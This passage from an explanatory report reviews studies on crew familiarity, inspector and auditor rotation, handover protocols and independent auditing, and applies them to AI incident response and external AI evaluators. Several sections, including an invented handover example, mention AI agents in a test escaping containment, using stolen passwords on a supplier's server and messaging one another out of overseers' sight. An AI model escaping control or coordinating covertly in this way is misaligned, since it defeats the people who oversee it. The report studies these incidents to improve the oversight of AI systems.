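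| First-day accidents expected if the risk is equal | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Accidents per 100,000 first days, given 11 accidents | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| Accidents per 100,000 other days, given 4 accidents | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| First-day risk compared with other days | About 38 times | About 6 times |

If pairs had lasted only 1.4 days on average, about 73% of all days would have been first days together, and the accidents would show no extra risk on those days.

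Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 11 accidents. If first days together were no riskier than other days, 11 or more of the 15 accidents would fall on a first day less than once in 1,000 tries, even at the higher base rate. The missing records are a bigger problem. Investigators might have been more likely to note how long the pilots had flown together when it was their first day. In the extreme case, where none of the 22 accidents without this information happened on a first day, the share would be 11 of 37, or 30%. That is almost exactly the small airline's base rate but still more than four times the major airline's.

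The base rates also come from a single month, three years after the last accident in the study, and airlines may have scheduled crews differently in the 1980s.

New pairs may also be less experienced than established ones. In 53% of the 32 accidents with data, the first officer was in the first year of that job at the airline. A new first officer starts out unfamiliar with every captain, so inexperience and unfamiliarity tend to occur together. More than half of the accident flights with data on delays were running late, compared with 17% to 35% of a sample of ordinary flights. The NTSB had too few accidents to analyse these factors together. Among the accidents, it also could not link a crew's familiarity to the number or type of errors the crew made.

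The types of error do suggest one way unfamiliarity could cause harm. In 31 of the 37 accidents, a pilot failed to notice or challenge a colleague's mistake. In 17, the captain made a poor tactical decision, most often by failing to act, and the first officer did not object. A first officer probably finds it harder to contradict a captain they met that morning than one they know. A forensic analyst who joins an AI response on its second night could have the same difficulty with the incident commander, particularly if the analyst's contract depends on the company's goodwill.

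### Tired crews in the simulator

A simulator lets researchers give every crew the same emergency. In *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (1986), Foushee, Lauber and colleagues tested 20 volunteer airline crews in a simulator for NASA to find out how fatigue affected their flying. Half the crews flew within two to three hours of finishing a demanding three-day schedule, and the rest flew after at least three days off duty.

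The flight began routinely. According to an account from Michael Schrage's book *Serious Play*, quoted on the blog Isegoria, bad weather then forced the crews to abandon their landing, and after that a hydraulic system failed. They had to choose another airport, lower the wheels and flaps by hand, and approach faster than usual.

The crews coming off duty were more tired, as the researchers expected. But an expert observer generally rated their performance significantly better, and they communicated more. According to Schrage, they also made fewer serious errors.

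The reason was that most of the tired crews had just flown together for three days, while the rested pilots usually had not worked together recently. When the researchers regrouped the crews by whether they had recently flown together, they found that this affected performance far more than fatigue did.

The airlines' schedules, rather than random assignment, determined which pilots had flown together. The tired crews had also had three days of recent flying practice, which might have helped them even with new partners. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign pilots to be rested or tired and to fly with a familiar or new partner. Still, the familiar crews did better even though fatigue should have made them worse, which suggests that familiarity, recent practice or both are quite important.

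The NTSB wrote that its accident data on newly paired crews supported NASA's simulator study. The two complement each other reasonably well, since the simulator crews all faced the same problem and the accident crews faced real ones. But the simulator result is based on 20 crews and an observer's judgement, and neither study separates the effect of familiarity from the effects of other factors that accompanied it.

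### When crews know each other too well

*Crew resource management* (Barker, Clothier and colleagues, 1996) compared nine US Air Force tanker crews whose members stayed together indefinitely with eight crews formed for a short period. All 17 crews flew the same simulated mission, which included an emergency.

The fixed crews made more minor errors, 4.4 per mission against 2.6. Barker and colleagues suggest that performance may decline when people become too familiar with each other. Perhaps crew members stop checking tasks they assume a colleague has done, though the study did not test any explanation.

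This is fairly weak evidence against long-standing teams. The researchers found no difference in major errors or in how well the crews worked together, and with only 17 crews, a few poor missions could change the averages. The NASA and Air Force results are also compatible, since people may gain a lot from their first few days together and then get careless after months or years. Neither study followed crews long enough to show when that might happen, so an AI company can't use them to decide whether to change its on-call pairs after six months or six years.

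### Changing people within a fixed pod

Hospitals cannot keep the same doctors and nurses together at all hours. In *Team Scaffolds*, Melissa Valentine and Amy Edmondson (2015) studied an emergency department that found a way to get some of the benefits of a team while its members kept changing.

Before the redesign, any nurse could work with any doctor, and a different group formed around each patient. This was flexible, but the staff were not accountable to one another for a patient's progress. They often did not know what their colleagues were working on, and nurses could find it uncomfortable to interrupt a doctor to ask.

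The department then divided its work among *pods*. Each pod had fixed roles for doctors and nurses, who shared responsibility for a group of patients. The people filling those roles still changed from shift to shift. A nurse starting a shift joined a pod and immediately knew which doctor to talk to and which patients they shared. Staff within a pod began to decide together which patients came first, keep one another informed and help when someone fell behind.

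Patients' time in the department fell by 40%. If the reduction was the same for every patient, a five-hour stay would become three hours. This is a large effect for a change that did not require staff to work with the same people the next day.

The study compared one hospital before and after the redesign, so other changes in the department could have contributed to the result. Pods also reduce the number of colleagues each person deals with during a shift, which creates some familiarity within a few hours, so the result does not show that fixed roles work without familiarity. Fixed roles alone would not explain the result either, because the department's doctors and nurses already had clearly different jobs. The redesign added a small group with shared responsibility for the same patients.

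An AI company could organise a large investigation in the same way. It could form pods of one forensic analyst, one alignment specialist and one engineer, instead of sending every technical question to a pool of engineers and every question about motives to a pool of alignment researchers. Each pod would take responsibility for a group of agents and explain what they did and why. At the end of a shift, each member would hand over to someone with the same skill. The hardest part may be finding enough alignment specialists to put one in every pod.

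### Routine work and unusual incidents

Surgeons replace joints and pilots land aircraft thousands of times, so people on these teams can learn each other's habits while doing nearly the same task. Some AI safety work is also repetitive. Evaluators run similar tests on each new model, and on-call staff sort alerts every week. The findings on familiarity are most likely to apply to this kind of work.

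In the earlier example of a core of 12 with two people on call each week, six fixed pairs would each serve together for almost nine weeks a year. If the company rotated evenly through all 66 possible pairs, most would serve together less than once a year, and an alert in the night would often reach two people who had never handled one together. Keeping a pair for several months and then changing partners would be a reasonable compromise, although no study shows the best interval.

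Responding to a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is much less repetitive. A company may have only one or two serious incidents a year, and the next may require different skills. A response team that worked together only in real emergencies would gain shared experience very slowly. Exercises could provide more, but the studies of surgeons, programmers and airline accidents measured experience from real work, so practice may not have the same effect as an equal amount of time spent on an actual investigation.

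People who have worked together could also share a wrong idea about an unusual event. If OpenAI's responders had handled many intrusions together, they might have repaired the software store faster in July 2026 but still missed the danger of restarting the tests.

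## Observational studies: what happens when inspectors and auditors rotate?

An inspector can also adopt a mistaken belief held by the company they inspect. An inspector who returns to a factory knows where to look, but may recheck last year's problems and miss a new one, or hesitate to write up a helpful manager. Rotation brings in someone who must learn the site from scratch but has no habits or friendships there.

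A good checklist can remind an inspector who works from habit to look somewhere new, but it does little when an inspector sees a problem and lets it go out of friendship, so the two need different remedies.

Nobody appears to have measured either effect among AI evaluators. Researchers have compared new and returning inspectors in factories, restaurants and medical device plants, and have studied what happens to company accounts when the auditor changes.

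### Factory audits

Clothing, electronics and toy brands use auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked exits and similar problems. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so permanent differences between factories could not explain the results. The firm told them it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. If so, it did not deliberately send its toughest auditors to the worst factories.

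The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer, or about 6.2. Other features of the audit mattered as much or more:

| Feature of the audit | Compared with | Violations recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | Nobody had | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more of the firm's courses | One course fewer | 2% more |
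| All-female team | All-male team | 6% more |
| Mixed team | All-male team | 7% more |
| The supplier or its agent paid | The brand paid | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | Nobody had | No clear difference |

The courses taught practical skills, such as spotting a falsified payroll, which may be why they made a difference and graduate degrees did not. An AI evaluator might likewise gain more from a week learning a company's log systems than from another general qualification.

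The findings on women may be harder to apply elsewhere. Auditors told the researchers that most factory workers were women, who spoke more openly to other women. That advantage depends on who holds the information, and an AI company's workforce is very different.

Experience mattered more than anything in the table. Teams recorded more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked at the auditing firm, though each extra year added less. The published estimates imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the firm would record about 20% more violations than an otherwise similar team whose longest-serving member had one. Replacing a returning auditor with five years' experience with a newcomer who has one could therefore lose much more than the 4% gained from a fresh look. Rotation makes most sense when the replacement is equally experienced, but AI evaluators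 have few such people to spare.

Several managers at auditing firms told the researchers that sending the same auditor back could make an audit quicker and cheaper, and few worried about what that auditor might overlook.

### What a violation count measures

When a new inspector reports more problems, conditions may have got worse, or the inspector may notice more or write up faults that a colleague would have let pass.

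The factory data show that a client could easily misread a falling violation count. A factory's second audit recorded on average 0.9 fewer violations than its first, after accounting for who carried it out. A returning auditor lowered the count by another 0.3. A brand that kept the same auditor would therefore have seen a fall of about 1.2, but three-quarters of that would have happened with a new auditor too. Factories presumably fixed some problems, though they may also have learned what to hide.

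Short and colleagues could separate the effect of a returning auditor from the usual improvement between audits, but they could not tell whether returning auditors noticed fewer violations or chose not to report more of those they noticed. Their count also gives every violation the same weight, so an experienced auditor who uncovers child labour but ignores an unmarked aisle would have the same score as a newcomer who reports the aisle but misses the child labour.

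Restaurant inspections in Florida give clearer evidence on detection. The state gave its inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, found that inspectors then recorded 11% more violations. The device is unlikely to have made kitchens dirtier, so most of the increase probably came from inspectors detecting more violations or writing up more of what they saw.

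Jin and Lee (2018) found in *A Tale of Repetition* that when a different inspector took over a restaurant's inspections, the new inspector typically reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous one had on the second visit.

The researchers adjusted for how strict each inspector usually was. They concluded that inspectors probably pay more attention on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones, but the results don't rule out the possibility that inspectors become more forgiving as they get to know an owner.

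The device raised detection nearly as much as a new inspector did, while letting the state keep its existing inspectors' knowledge. An AI evaluator could similarly try a standing list of places to check, including ones where earlier visits found nothing. These two results don't show whether a good list would remove the need for rotation or whether the two gains would add up.

Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, argue that scheduling can change how strict an inspector is. If a study compares a new inspector's Monday visits with a returning inspector's Friday visits, some of the difference may be due to the day rather than to the change of inspector.

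### Recalls as a test of inspections

Another way to judge an inspection is by what happens to the products afterwards. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) used this approach for medical devices over seven years in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*. The study covered 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017).

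The risk of a later recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first. The 57% figure is less well supported because the data include only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

The investigator's verdict also became less useful with repeat visits. Normally, a plant that needed no corrective action had a lower risk of recalls than one that received the toughest verdict. According to the estimates in the appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, each extra visit by the same investigator cancelled roughly half of that difference. After two or three visits, a clean report would have been of little use to the FDA in predicting recalls.

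The researchers found that neither a plant's previous verdict nor its recent recalls predicted whether it would get a returning investigator. They checked this because the FDA might have kept sending the same investigator back to troublesome plants, which would make familiarity look dangerous when the plants were the problem.

Siemsen suggests that plants relax their standards once managers know the investigator. But if plants got worse and investigators noticed, tough verdicts should have become more common, and the study found no clear change. This suggests that investigators also became somewhat less attentive or less firm. However, the estimate is imprecise and is consistent with anything from about an 18% fall in the odds of a tough verdict per visit to a 27% rise.

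Ball prefers recalls to violation counts because companies find recalls hard to manipulate, according to Today's Medical Developments. Recalls are a better measure for this purpose, but a careful inspection can lead to one by uncovering a fault in devices already on sale, which would make a good investigator look bad.

The order of visits also seems to matter. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and the recall risk was higher for these visits. When investigators returned after someone else had inspected the plant, the risk was about 40% lower than the model would otherwise predict, though the size of this reduction is uncertain because there were only 423 such visits. A returning investigator may benefit from both earlier knowledge of the plant and a colleague's recent findings.

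The researchers propose barring investigators from inspecting the same plant twice, or from inspecting it twice in a row. They estimate that rotation could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, and add $800,000 to the FDA's travel costs. That is $8,000 per recall avoided, which is cheap if the projection from past inspections is right.

AI companies could apply the second rule to their risk reports. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's February and August 2026 reports. Another evaluator could review the next report, and METR could review the one after that. METR could then compare its findings with the other evaluator's, and Anthropic would find it harder to predict what a reviewer would look for. The difficulty is finding a second evaluator with enough access and skill.

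### Rotating the partners who audit company accounts

An audit partner is the senior accountant who leads the audit of a company's accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US audits to change both the lead partner and the partner who reviews the work at least every five years, according to Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation*. Researchers can therefore study changes made because of the legal deadline rather than in response to trouble.

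*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang) uses Chinese data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors obtain before a company publishes its accounts. Such data are unusual because outsiders normally see only the finished accounts.

According to ACCA (2018), an accountants' professional body, auditors made adjustments in 77% of cases in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and 75% in the new partner's first year, compared with 66% in years unaffected by rotation. Nearly twice as many adjustments lowered profits as raised them, so auditors were mostly correcting overstated profits. The reductions averaged 16.2% of reported profit.

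A fresh look could explain the rise in the first year, but not the rise in the last year, when the outgoing partner already knew the client well. Partners may become more careful when they know that a successor will soon read their files. If so, an AI evaluator might get some of the benefit of rotation by announcing early that another team will review its work.

Zhang linked the results to the importance of personal relationships in Chinese business, where a long association between auditor and client may encourage collusion. The gains could therefore be smaller in other countries.

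Evidence from the United States is less favourable to rotation. Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, found lower reporting quality in a new partner's first two years than in the outgoing partner's last two. The problem was more common among larger clients. Outside the four biggest accounting firms, the difficulties lasted at least three years.

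One would expect that pattern if rotation destroys useful knowledge. A new partner has to learn how the business makes money, where its estimates are weakest and which of its managers' explanations need checking. A large company takes longer to learn, and a partner at a small accounting firm probably has fewer colleagues who can help.

The two studies also use different baselines. Lennox and colleagues compared the years around a change with ordinary years, while Litt and colleagues compared the years after a change with those just before it. If American partners also become more careful before they leave, the American comparison would exaggerate how far audit quality falls below its usual level, though quality would still have fallen from one partner to the next.

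Other American research found smaller effects. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes two studies that detected no significant decline in quality over partners' five-year terms and little or no improvement when a new partner took over. One of them found some signs that quality fell after the change. These results are reassuring about five-year terms, but they don't show what would happen if a partner stayed for ten years.

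Further research has not settled the question. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) examined 128 studies and found the evidence fragmented and specific to individual countries. Most of the studies concerned rotation of the accounting firm rather than the partner. Replacing the firm loses more knowledge than replacing the partner, because a new partner can still ask the old team and read its files. The US General Accounting Office cited that loss in 2003 when it concluded that mandatory firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits.

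An AI company faces the same choice between rotating individual evaluators and rotating the organization they work for. METR would keep its notes and methods if one of its researchers replaced another. Switching from METR to Apollo Research would bring in different methods, but confidentiality rules might prevent METR from handing over much of what it had learned.

The results are less encouraging than at the device plants when audit partners return to a client after a compulsory absence, called a cooling-off period. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that returning partners tended to treat former clients more favourably. Companies that had faced larger adjustments just before the cooling-off period ended were more likely to get their old partner back.

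The two findings could differ because audit clients have more influence over who checks them than device plants do. A client unhappy with a strict new partner may ask for the old one back, whereas a device plant does not hire its FDA investigator. If AI companies choose which evaluators to invite back, a gap between visits may do little to protect the evaluators' independence.

### Examiners who work inside banks

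Anthropic compared METR's researchers to bank examiners. Those examiners see internal records and talk to staff throughout the year, while factory auditors visit only occasionally, so the examiners' experience is closer to that of embedded evaluators.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* relied heavily on interviews with New York Fed staff. Some thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so were less forceful in looking for problems and following up on them. Staff also described pressure to reach consensus and reluctance to speak up.

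These accounts are good evidence that people inside the organisation saw deference as a problem, but much weaker evidence about its cause. Beim did not compare examiners who had spent different lengths of time at a bank, and his interviewees already knew how the crisis had turned out. An examiner who seemed deferential may have been too close to the bank, or may have learned that superiors at the Fed would not back a challenge.

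Capture is the process by which supervisors come to side with the firms they supervise. One interviewee recalled seeing it set in within three weeks on the job. If capture can happen that fast, limiting each posting to several years cannot prevent it. Managers would also have to support examiners who raise awkward findings, starting in the examiners' first month.

The New York Fed reorganised its bank supervision in 2011 and brought in more specialists in particular risks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal regulator, generally moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years. These policies show that regulators took the danger of deference seriously, but not that rotation reduced it. Regulators also tightened capital requirements and stress tests after the financial crisis, so it is hard to tell whether a new examiner made a bank safer.

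Unlike a bank, which cannot send its regulator away, an AI company can decline to invite an evaluator back. Rotating METR's staff would not change the pressure this puts on METR as an organization.

### How long to stay and how to hand over

The studies don't establish an ideal length for a tour. Those of factories, restaurants and device plants count visits, so their results are hard to apply to an evaluator who spends six months inside a company. The American research on audit partners gives modest support for terms of up to five years, but auditing rules and records change slowly. An AI company can replace its models and training methods several times in five years, so an evaluator's knowledge may go out of date well before such a term ends.

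Very short tours can end before a newcomer becomes fully effective. If a new audit partner's work suffers for two years, that is 40% of a five-year term but all of a two-year one. Nobody has measured how long this takes for embedded evaluators. They could start by recording when each newcomer first finds a relevant file unaided, questions a company's explanation with evidence, or reports a problem that the existing team had missed.

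Overlap between old and new staff should reduce the loss, but the evidence is limited. Some audit opinions carry two auditors' signatures, so researchers can compare replacing one auditor at a time with replacing both together. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025) found partial support for a benefit from staggered rotation compared with no rotation.

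The factory audits suggest that overlap has limits, because putting a newcomer beside a returning auditor did not clearly remove the effect of familiarity. Short and colleagues counted a team as returning even if only one member had been to the factory before, and their results were similar when they left out auditors who worked alone. The newcomer may have followed the colleague who already knew the factory.

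Suppose six evaluators each spend 18 months in post at an AI company, and two of them change every six months. With the three-month overlap that the NRC uses for some resident inspectors, the company would host eight evaluators half the time and six the rest, an average of seven. If all six changed at once with the same overlap, the average over 18 months would also be seven. But the handover would require room and approvals for 12 people, and when it ended, nobody on the team would have been there for more than three months.

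The staggered team always keeps four people who know the company and costs no more on average. Newcomers could protect their fresh view by spending their first week examining a sample of records and writing down their own questions before reading their predecessors' notes.

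## Experiments: changing members, handing over work and paying auditors

A team of six that replaces two people every six months always has both old and new members. Laboratory experiments suggest that this mixture has its own weakness, because the people who stay may keep working as if they were still in the old team.

### Who knows what

People who work together learn which colleague to ask about which subject. Psychologists call this shared knowledge, and the habits of asking and answering that go with it, a *transactive memory system*. Lewis and Herndon (2011) trace much of the research to a 1995 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which groups assembled electronic equipment. Groups whose members had learned the task together remembered more of it, coordinated better and performed better than groups whose members had learned it separately. Liang and colleagues attributed the difference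 to members' shared knowledge of who knew what.

An outdated understanding of who knows what can hurt a group's performance. In *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007) replaced some members of trained groups to find out how a group could use both the old members' shared knowledge and a newcomer's expertise. The old members tended to rely on the original group's division of knowledge, and the partly changed groups performed worse as a result.

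Suppose Ana knows the logs, Ben knows how the company trains its models, and Chloe knows the law. Chloe leaves, and the company borrows Dev, a forensic analyst who reads logs faster than Ana does. Out of habit, Ana and Ben still treat log questions as Ana's job, so the team rarely uses Dev's skill. They also half expect Dev to handle legal questions, as Chloe did, and don't notice that no one on the team knows the law anymore.

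A permanent core with a mission module is in this position by design, because the core's members already share a picture of who knows what, and it doesn't include the specialists. That picture can become wrong even if nobody leaves. Kush (2016) considers changes of role as well as turnover. Moving Ana to communications would mislead her colleagues in much the same way as her departure would.

Temporary members can also help a group. *Membership Matters* (Arrow and McGrath, 1993) followed 22 groups of three to five people, some of which had to take in a "guest" for a time. Groups with a guest, and groups whose membership changed for ordinary reasons such as absence, did better on a task that involved reflecting on how they worked, but not on other tasks. A guest may prompt people to explain habits they have stopped noticing, which would be useful in a post-incident review. But the absences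 were not randomly assigned, and 22 groups is a small sample.

Most of this research concerns newcomers. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, notes that teams also lose members without replacement or exchange them for experienced employees from elsewhere in the organisation, and that little is known about how either change affects a team. AI companies make both kinds of change. When Anthropic moved its product engineers into security, the teams they left had to manage without them, and the teams they joined gained people who knew the company but were new to security work.

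### Mixed drone crews

Experiments with simulated drones are more encouraging about new teammates. In *Changes in team composition after a break*, Gorman, Cooke and colleagues had teams fly a drone and photograph ground targets. After a break, some people returned to the same team and others joined a team with new teammates. Mixing the teams and lengthening the break both reduced performance, but only briefly.

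In *Team coordination dynamics* (2010), the researchers also used the simulator to introduce "roadblocks", unfamiliar changes to the task that the usual routine could not handle. The mixed teams adapted better than the teams with a long history together. Their coordination was also more stable, meaning that it settled again after a disturbance, and more stable teams overcame more roadblocks.

One possible reason why new teammates helped here but hurt in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues is that the tasks differed. Knowing who knows what is most useful when the work resembles the training, and a settled routine can get in the way when it doesn't. Another is that the jobs were divided differently. Flying an aircraft and taking a photograph are separate jobs, so a drone crew can probably tell from a newcomer's position what that person knows, whereas Ana and Ben had no such clue about Dev.

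How much of a team changes may also matter. Members of a mixed drone team had little shared history, so they had to work out how to coordinate. In a partly changed group, the old members have a routine that still seems to work. If this explanation is right, adding two strangers to a core of four could be more awkward at first than putting six strangers together, provided all six know their roles. Neither experiment compared the two directly.

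The drone results are compatible with the finding that airline crews and surgical teams usually do better when their members have worked together before. A short drop in performance does no harm in a simulator, but a newly paired crew with a failing hydraulic system may not have time to adapt. An AI company would do well to let that drop happen in an exercise, before it needs the specialists.

### Practising with surprises

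*Cross-training* means teaching team members something about each other's jobs. *Training adaptive teams* (2010) compared it with two other ways of training drone teams. Procedural training taught a fixed way of working together. *Perturbation training* disrupted the usual way of coordinating during practice, so teams had to find other ways to do the job.

Cross-trained teams learned significantly more about how the team worked, and scored highest on average in one of the critical tests. Procedurally trained teams adapted worst. The researchers concluded that perturbation training could produce more adaptive teams than cross-training, although cross-training also had benefits.

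This is a concern for response playbooks, because a team that rehearses one the same way each time is getting something close to procedural training. The organiser could easily add a surprise halfway through an exercise, such as cutting off the chat system, sending the incident commander home or announcing that the forensic analyst has lost access to the logs. OpenAI's responders faced a similar surprise when the agents escaped through the rebuilt software store.

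Teams can also prepare by concept mapping, which means drawing a diagram of a subject and the links between its parts. *The effect of a concept mapping intervention on shared cognition* tested 44 three-person teams in an emergency-management simulation whose task changed partway through. The experiment measured how far performance dropped after the change and how quickly it rose again, and the findings suggest that mapping helped teams recover.

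Something similar might help with the problem Lewis and colleagues found. When borrowed specialists join an AI incident response, the combined team could spend ten minutes listing who can read which logs, who knows how the model was trained, who may contact other companies, and which of the core's usual experts are absent. Ana and Ben would have seen from such a list that they needed a lawyer.

There is little reason to expect the skills gained in one exercise to last long. Arthur et al. (2025) say that research on how teams lose skills is very limited. They trained 27 three-person teams for five hours over two days and brought them back after an average of 73 days. The reserve corps that LawAI proposes would meet about twice a year, so the gaps between its meetings would be roughly two and a half times as long.

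### The I-PASS handover

Every change of shift is also a change of members, and hospitals have tested how to make it safer. I-PASS is a programme for junior doctors who hand over patients at the end of a shift. The name stands for the five parts of a handover:

- **I**llness severity: how sick the patient is.
- **P**atient summary: what has happened so far, and the current plan.
- **A**ction list: what the next doctor must do.
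- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **S**ynthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor repeats the main points, and the outgoing one corrects any mistakes.

Nine children's hospital training programmes in the United States and Canada introduced I-PASS between 2011 and 2013. Besides a memory aid, the doctors got a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, a computer course, a standard written form and feedback from senior doctors who watched them hand over. The programmes also used posters and a logo to encourage them to keep using I-PASS.

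*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared the six months before the programme with six months after it, at the same time of year in each hospital. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% fewer |
| Harm to patients that doctors could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% fewer |
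| Harm from treatment that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | No clear change |

The handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient against 2.4. Doctors spent no less time with patients.

Like the study of emergency-department pods, this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes could have caused the improvement. A randomised trial could have accounted for many of those changes, because they would also have affected the hospitals without the programme.

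The study had some protection against this. The hospitals started in three waves, so a single event was unlikely to explain all the results. Harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, whereas a general improvement in care or a change in record-keeping might have reduced it too. The two doctors who classified each suspected error did not know whether the programme had started, although the nurses who looked for errors did.

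Handovers improved at every hospital, but errors fell significantly at only six of the nine. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, while medication errors, the largest group, did not change significantly. Better handovers may prevent only errors caused by one doctor not knowing what another knew.

A later trial in Argentina did use random assignment. Six children's intensive care units adopted a Spanish version of I-PASS at different times, in a random order, so that researchers could compare units using it with units still waiting. The doctors' handovers again became more complete without taking longer, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without the programme.

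The Argentine trial reviewed only 1,465 patient records, and its estimate was consistent with effects from a 26% reduction in preventable harm to a 34% increase. That range narrowly excludes the 30% reduction found in North America. Intensive care patients are sicker and more closely monitored than those on ordinary wards, so I-PASS may work in one setting and not the other. It is also possible that I-PASS improves what people say at a handover more reliably than what happens to patients.

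### A sample handover for an AI incident

I-PASS still seems worth trying in AI incident response. It takes minutes, and the failure it addresses has already happened, when news of the agents' message board did not reach OpenAI's incident leaders.

The table gives an example from an invented incident, in which the incident commander hands over to the night shift at 20:00 on the first day.

| Part of the handover | What the outgoing commander passes on |
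|---|---|
| Severity | High. Agents used a stolen password on a supplier's server. We have not confirmed that all of them have stopped. |
| Summary | At 09:10 a monitor flagged agents in a cyber test writing messages to one another. We stopped the test at 09:40 and copied the logs. We have read 14 of 60 transcripts. We know how the agents got out but not why they tried. |
| Action list | Priya cancels the six remaining passwords by 21:00. Tomas calls the supplier's head of security by 20:30. The forensic analysts read the transcripts from 07:00 to 09:00 first. |
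| What might go wrong | If an agent becomes active again, isolate the cluster at once and then wake the head of safety. Do not restart the test, even if engineering says the hole is closed. |
| Repeat back | The incoming commander repeats the severity, both deadlines and the rule about restarting. The outgoing commander corrects any mistakes before leaving. |

Separating "how" from "why" in the summary matters most here. A written note that nobody had explained the agents' motive would have given OpenAI's next shift a reason to object to restarting the tests in July.

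An AI incident may involve hundreds of agents and several companies, which is too much for one commander to hand over in a few minutes. Pods would help, because their members could hand over the details of each agent while the commanders covered only the overall situation.

An AI company could also improve on the hospital study with little extra work. If it has several on-call teams, it could introduce the form to them in random order, as the Argentine units did, and then ask each incoming shift a few factual questions an hour after the handover. Serious incidents are too rare to show an effect within a year, but ordinary alerts could because they happen every week.

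### Auditors whom the plants did not hire

Handovers and training can make a team more competent, but a competent evaluator may still report what the client wants to hear. The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

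The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants near Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half the plants for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors got a fixed fee from a central fund. At 45,000 rupees, or about $900, it covered an honest audit with a small profit.
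- Engineering colleges that did not compete for this work made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' results.

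| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors had tended to report readings that would not attract attention. For one air pollutant, 73% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat checks.

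Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. The reform changed the behaviour of existing auditors, so it did not depend on finding more honest ones.

Plants under the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

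The average reduction depends partly on extremely high readings at several plants under the old system. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the high readings were real, but the evidence for an effect on reporting is stronger than the evidence for an effect on pollution.

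### Why Gujarat is not a test of rotation

The experiment tested all four parts of the reform together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But this evidence is not experimental, because the pay change applied to every plant in the reformed system at once, at the start of a new year.

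The effect of rotation is especially hard to isolate. The researchers allocated auditors afresh at the start of each year, so some plants probably got a new auditor as well as an independent one. An experiment on rotation would need to give every plant an independent auditor and then change the auditor at only half of them.

Under the old system's rotation rule, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. False reporting was common anyway. The rotation rule may still have prevented something worse, or the regulator may not have enforced it, but a time limit clearly was not enough while plants could choose a lenient replacement. An AI company that had to change evaluators every three years, but chose each new one itself, could also choose lenient ones.

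Gujarat's regulator later adopted part of the reform. New guidelines in 2015 required auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is a research centre that specialises in randomised evaluations, and the four researchers belong to its network.

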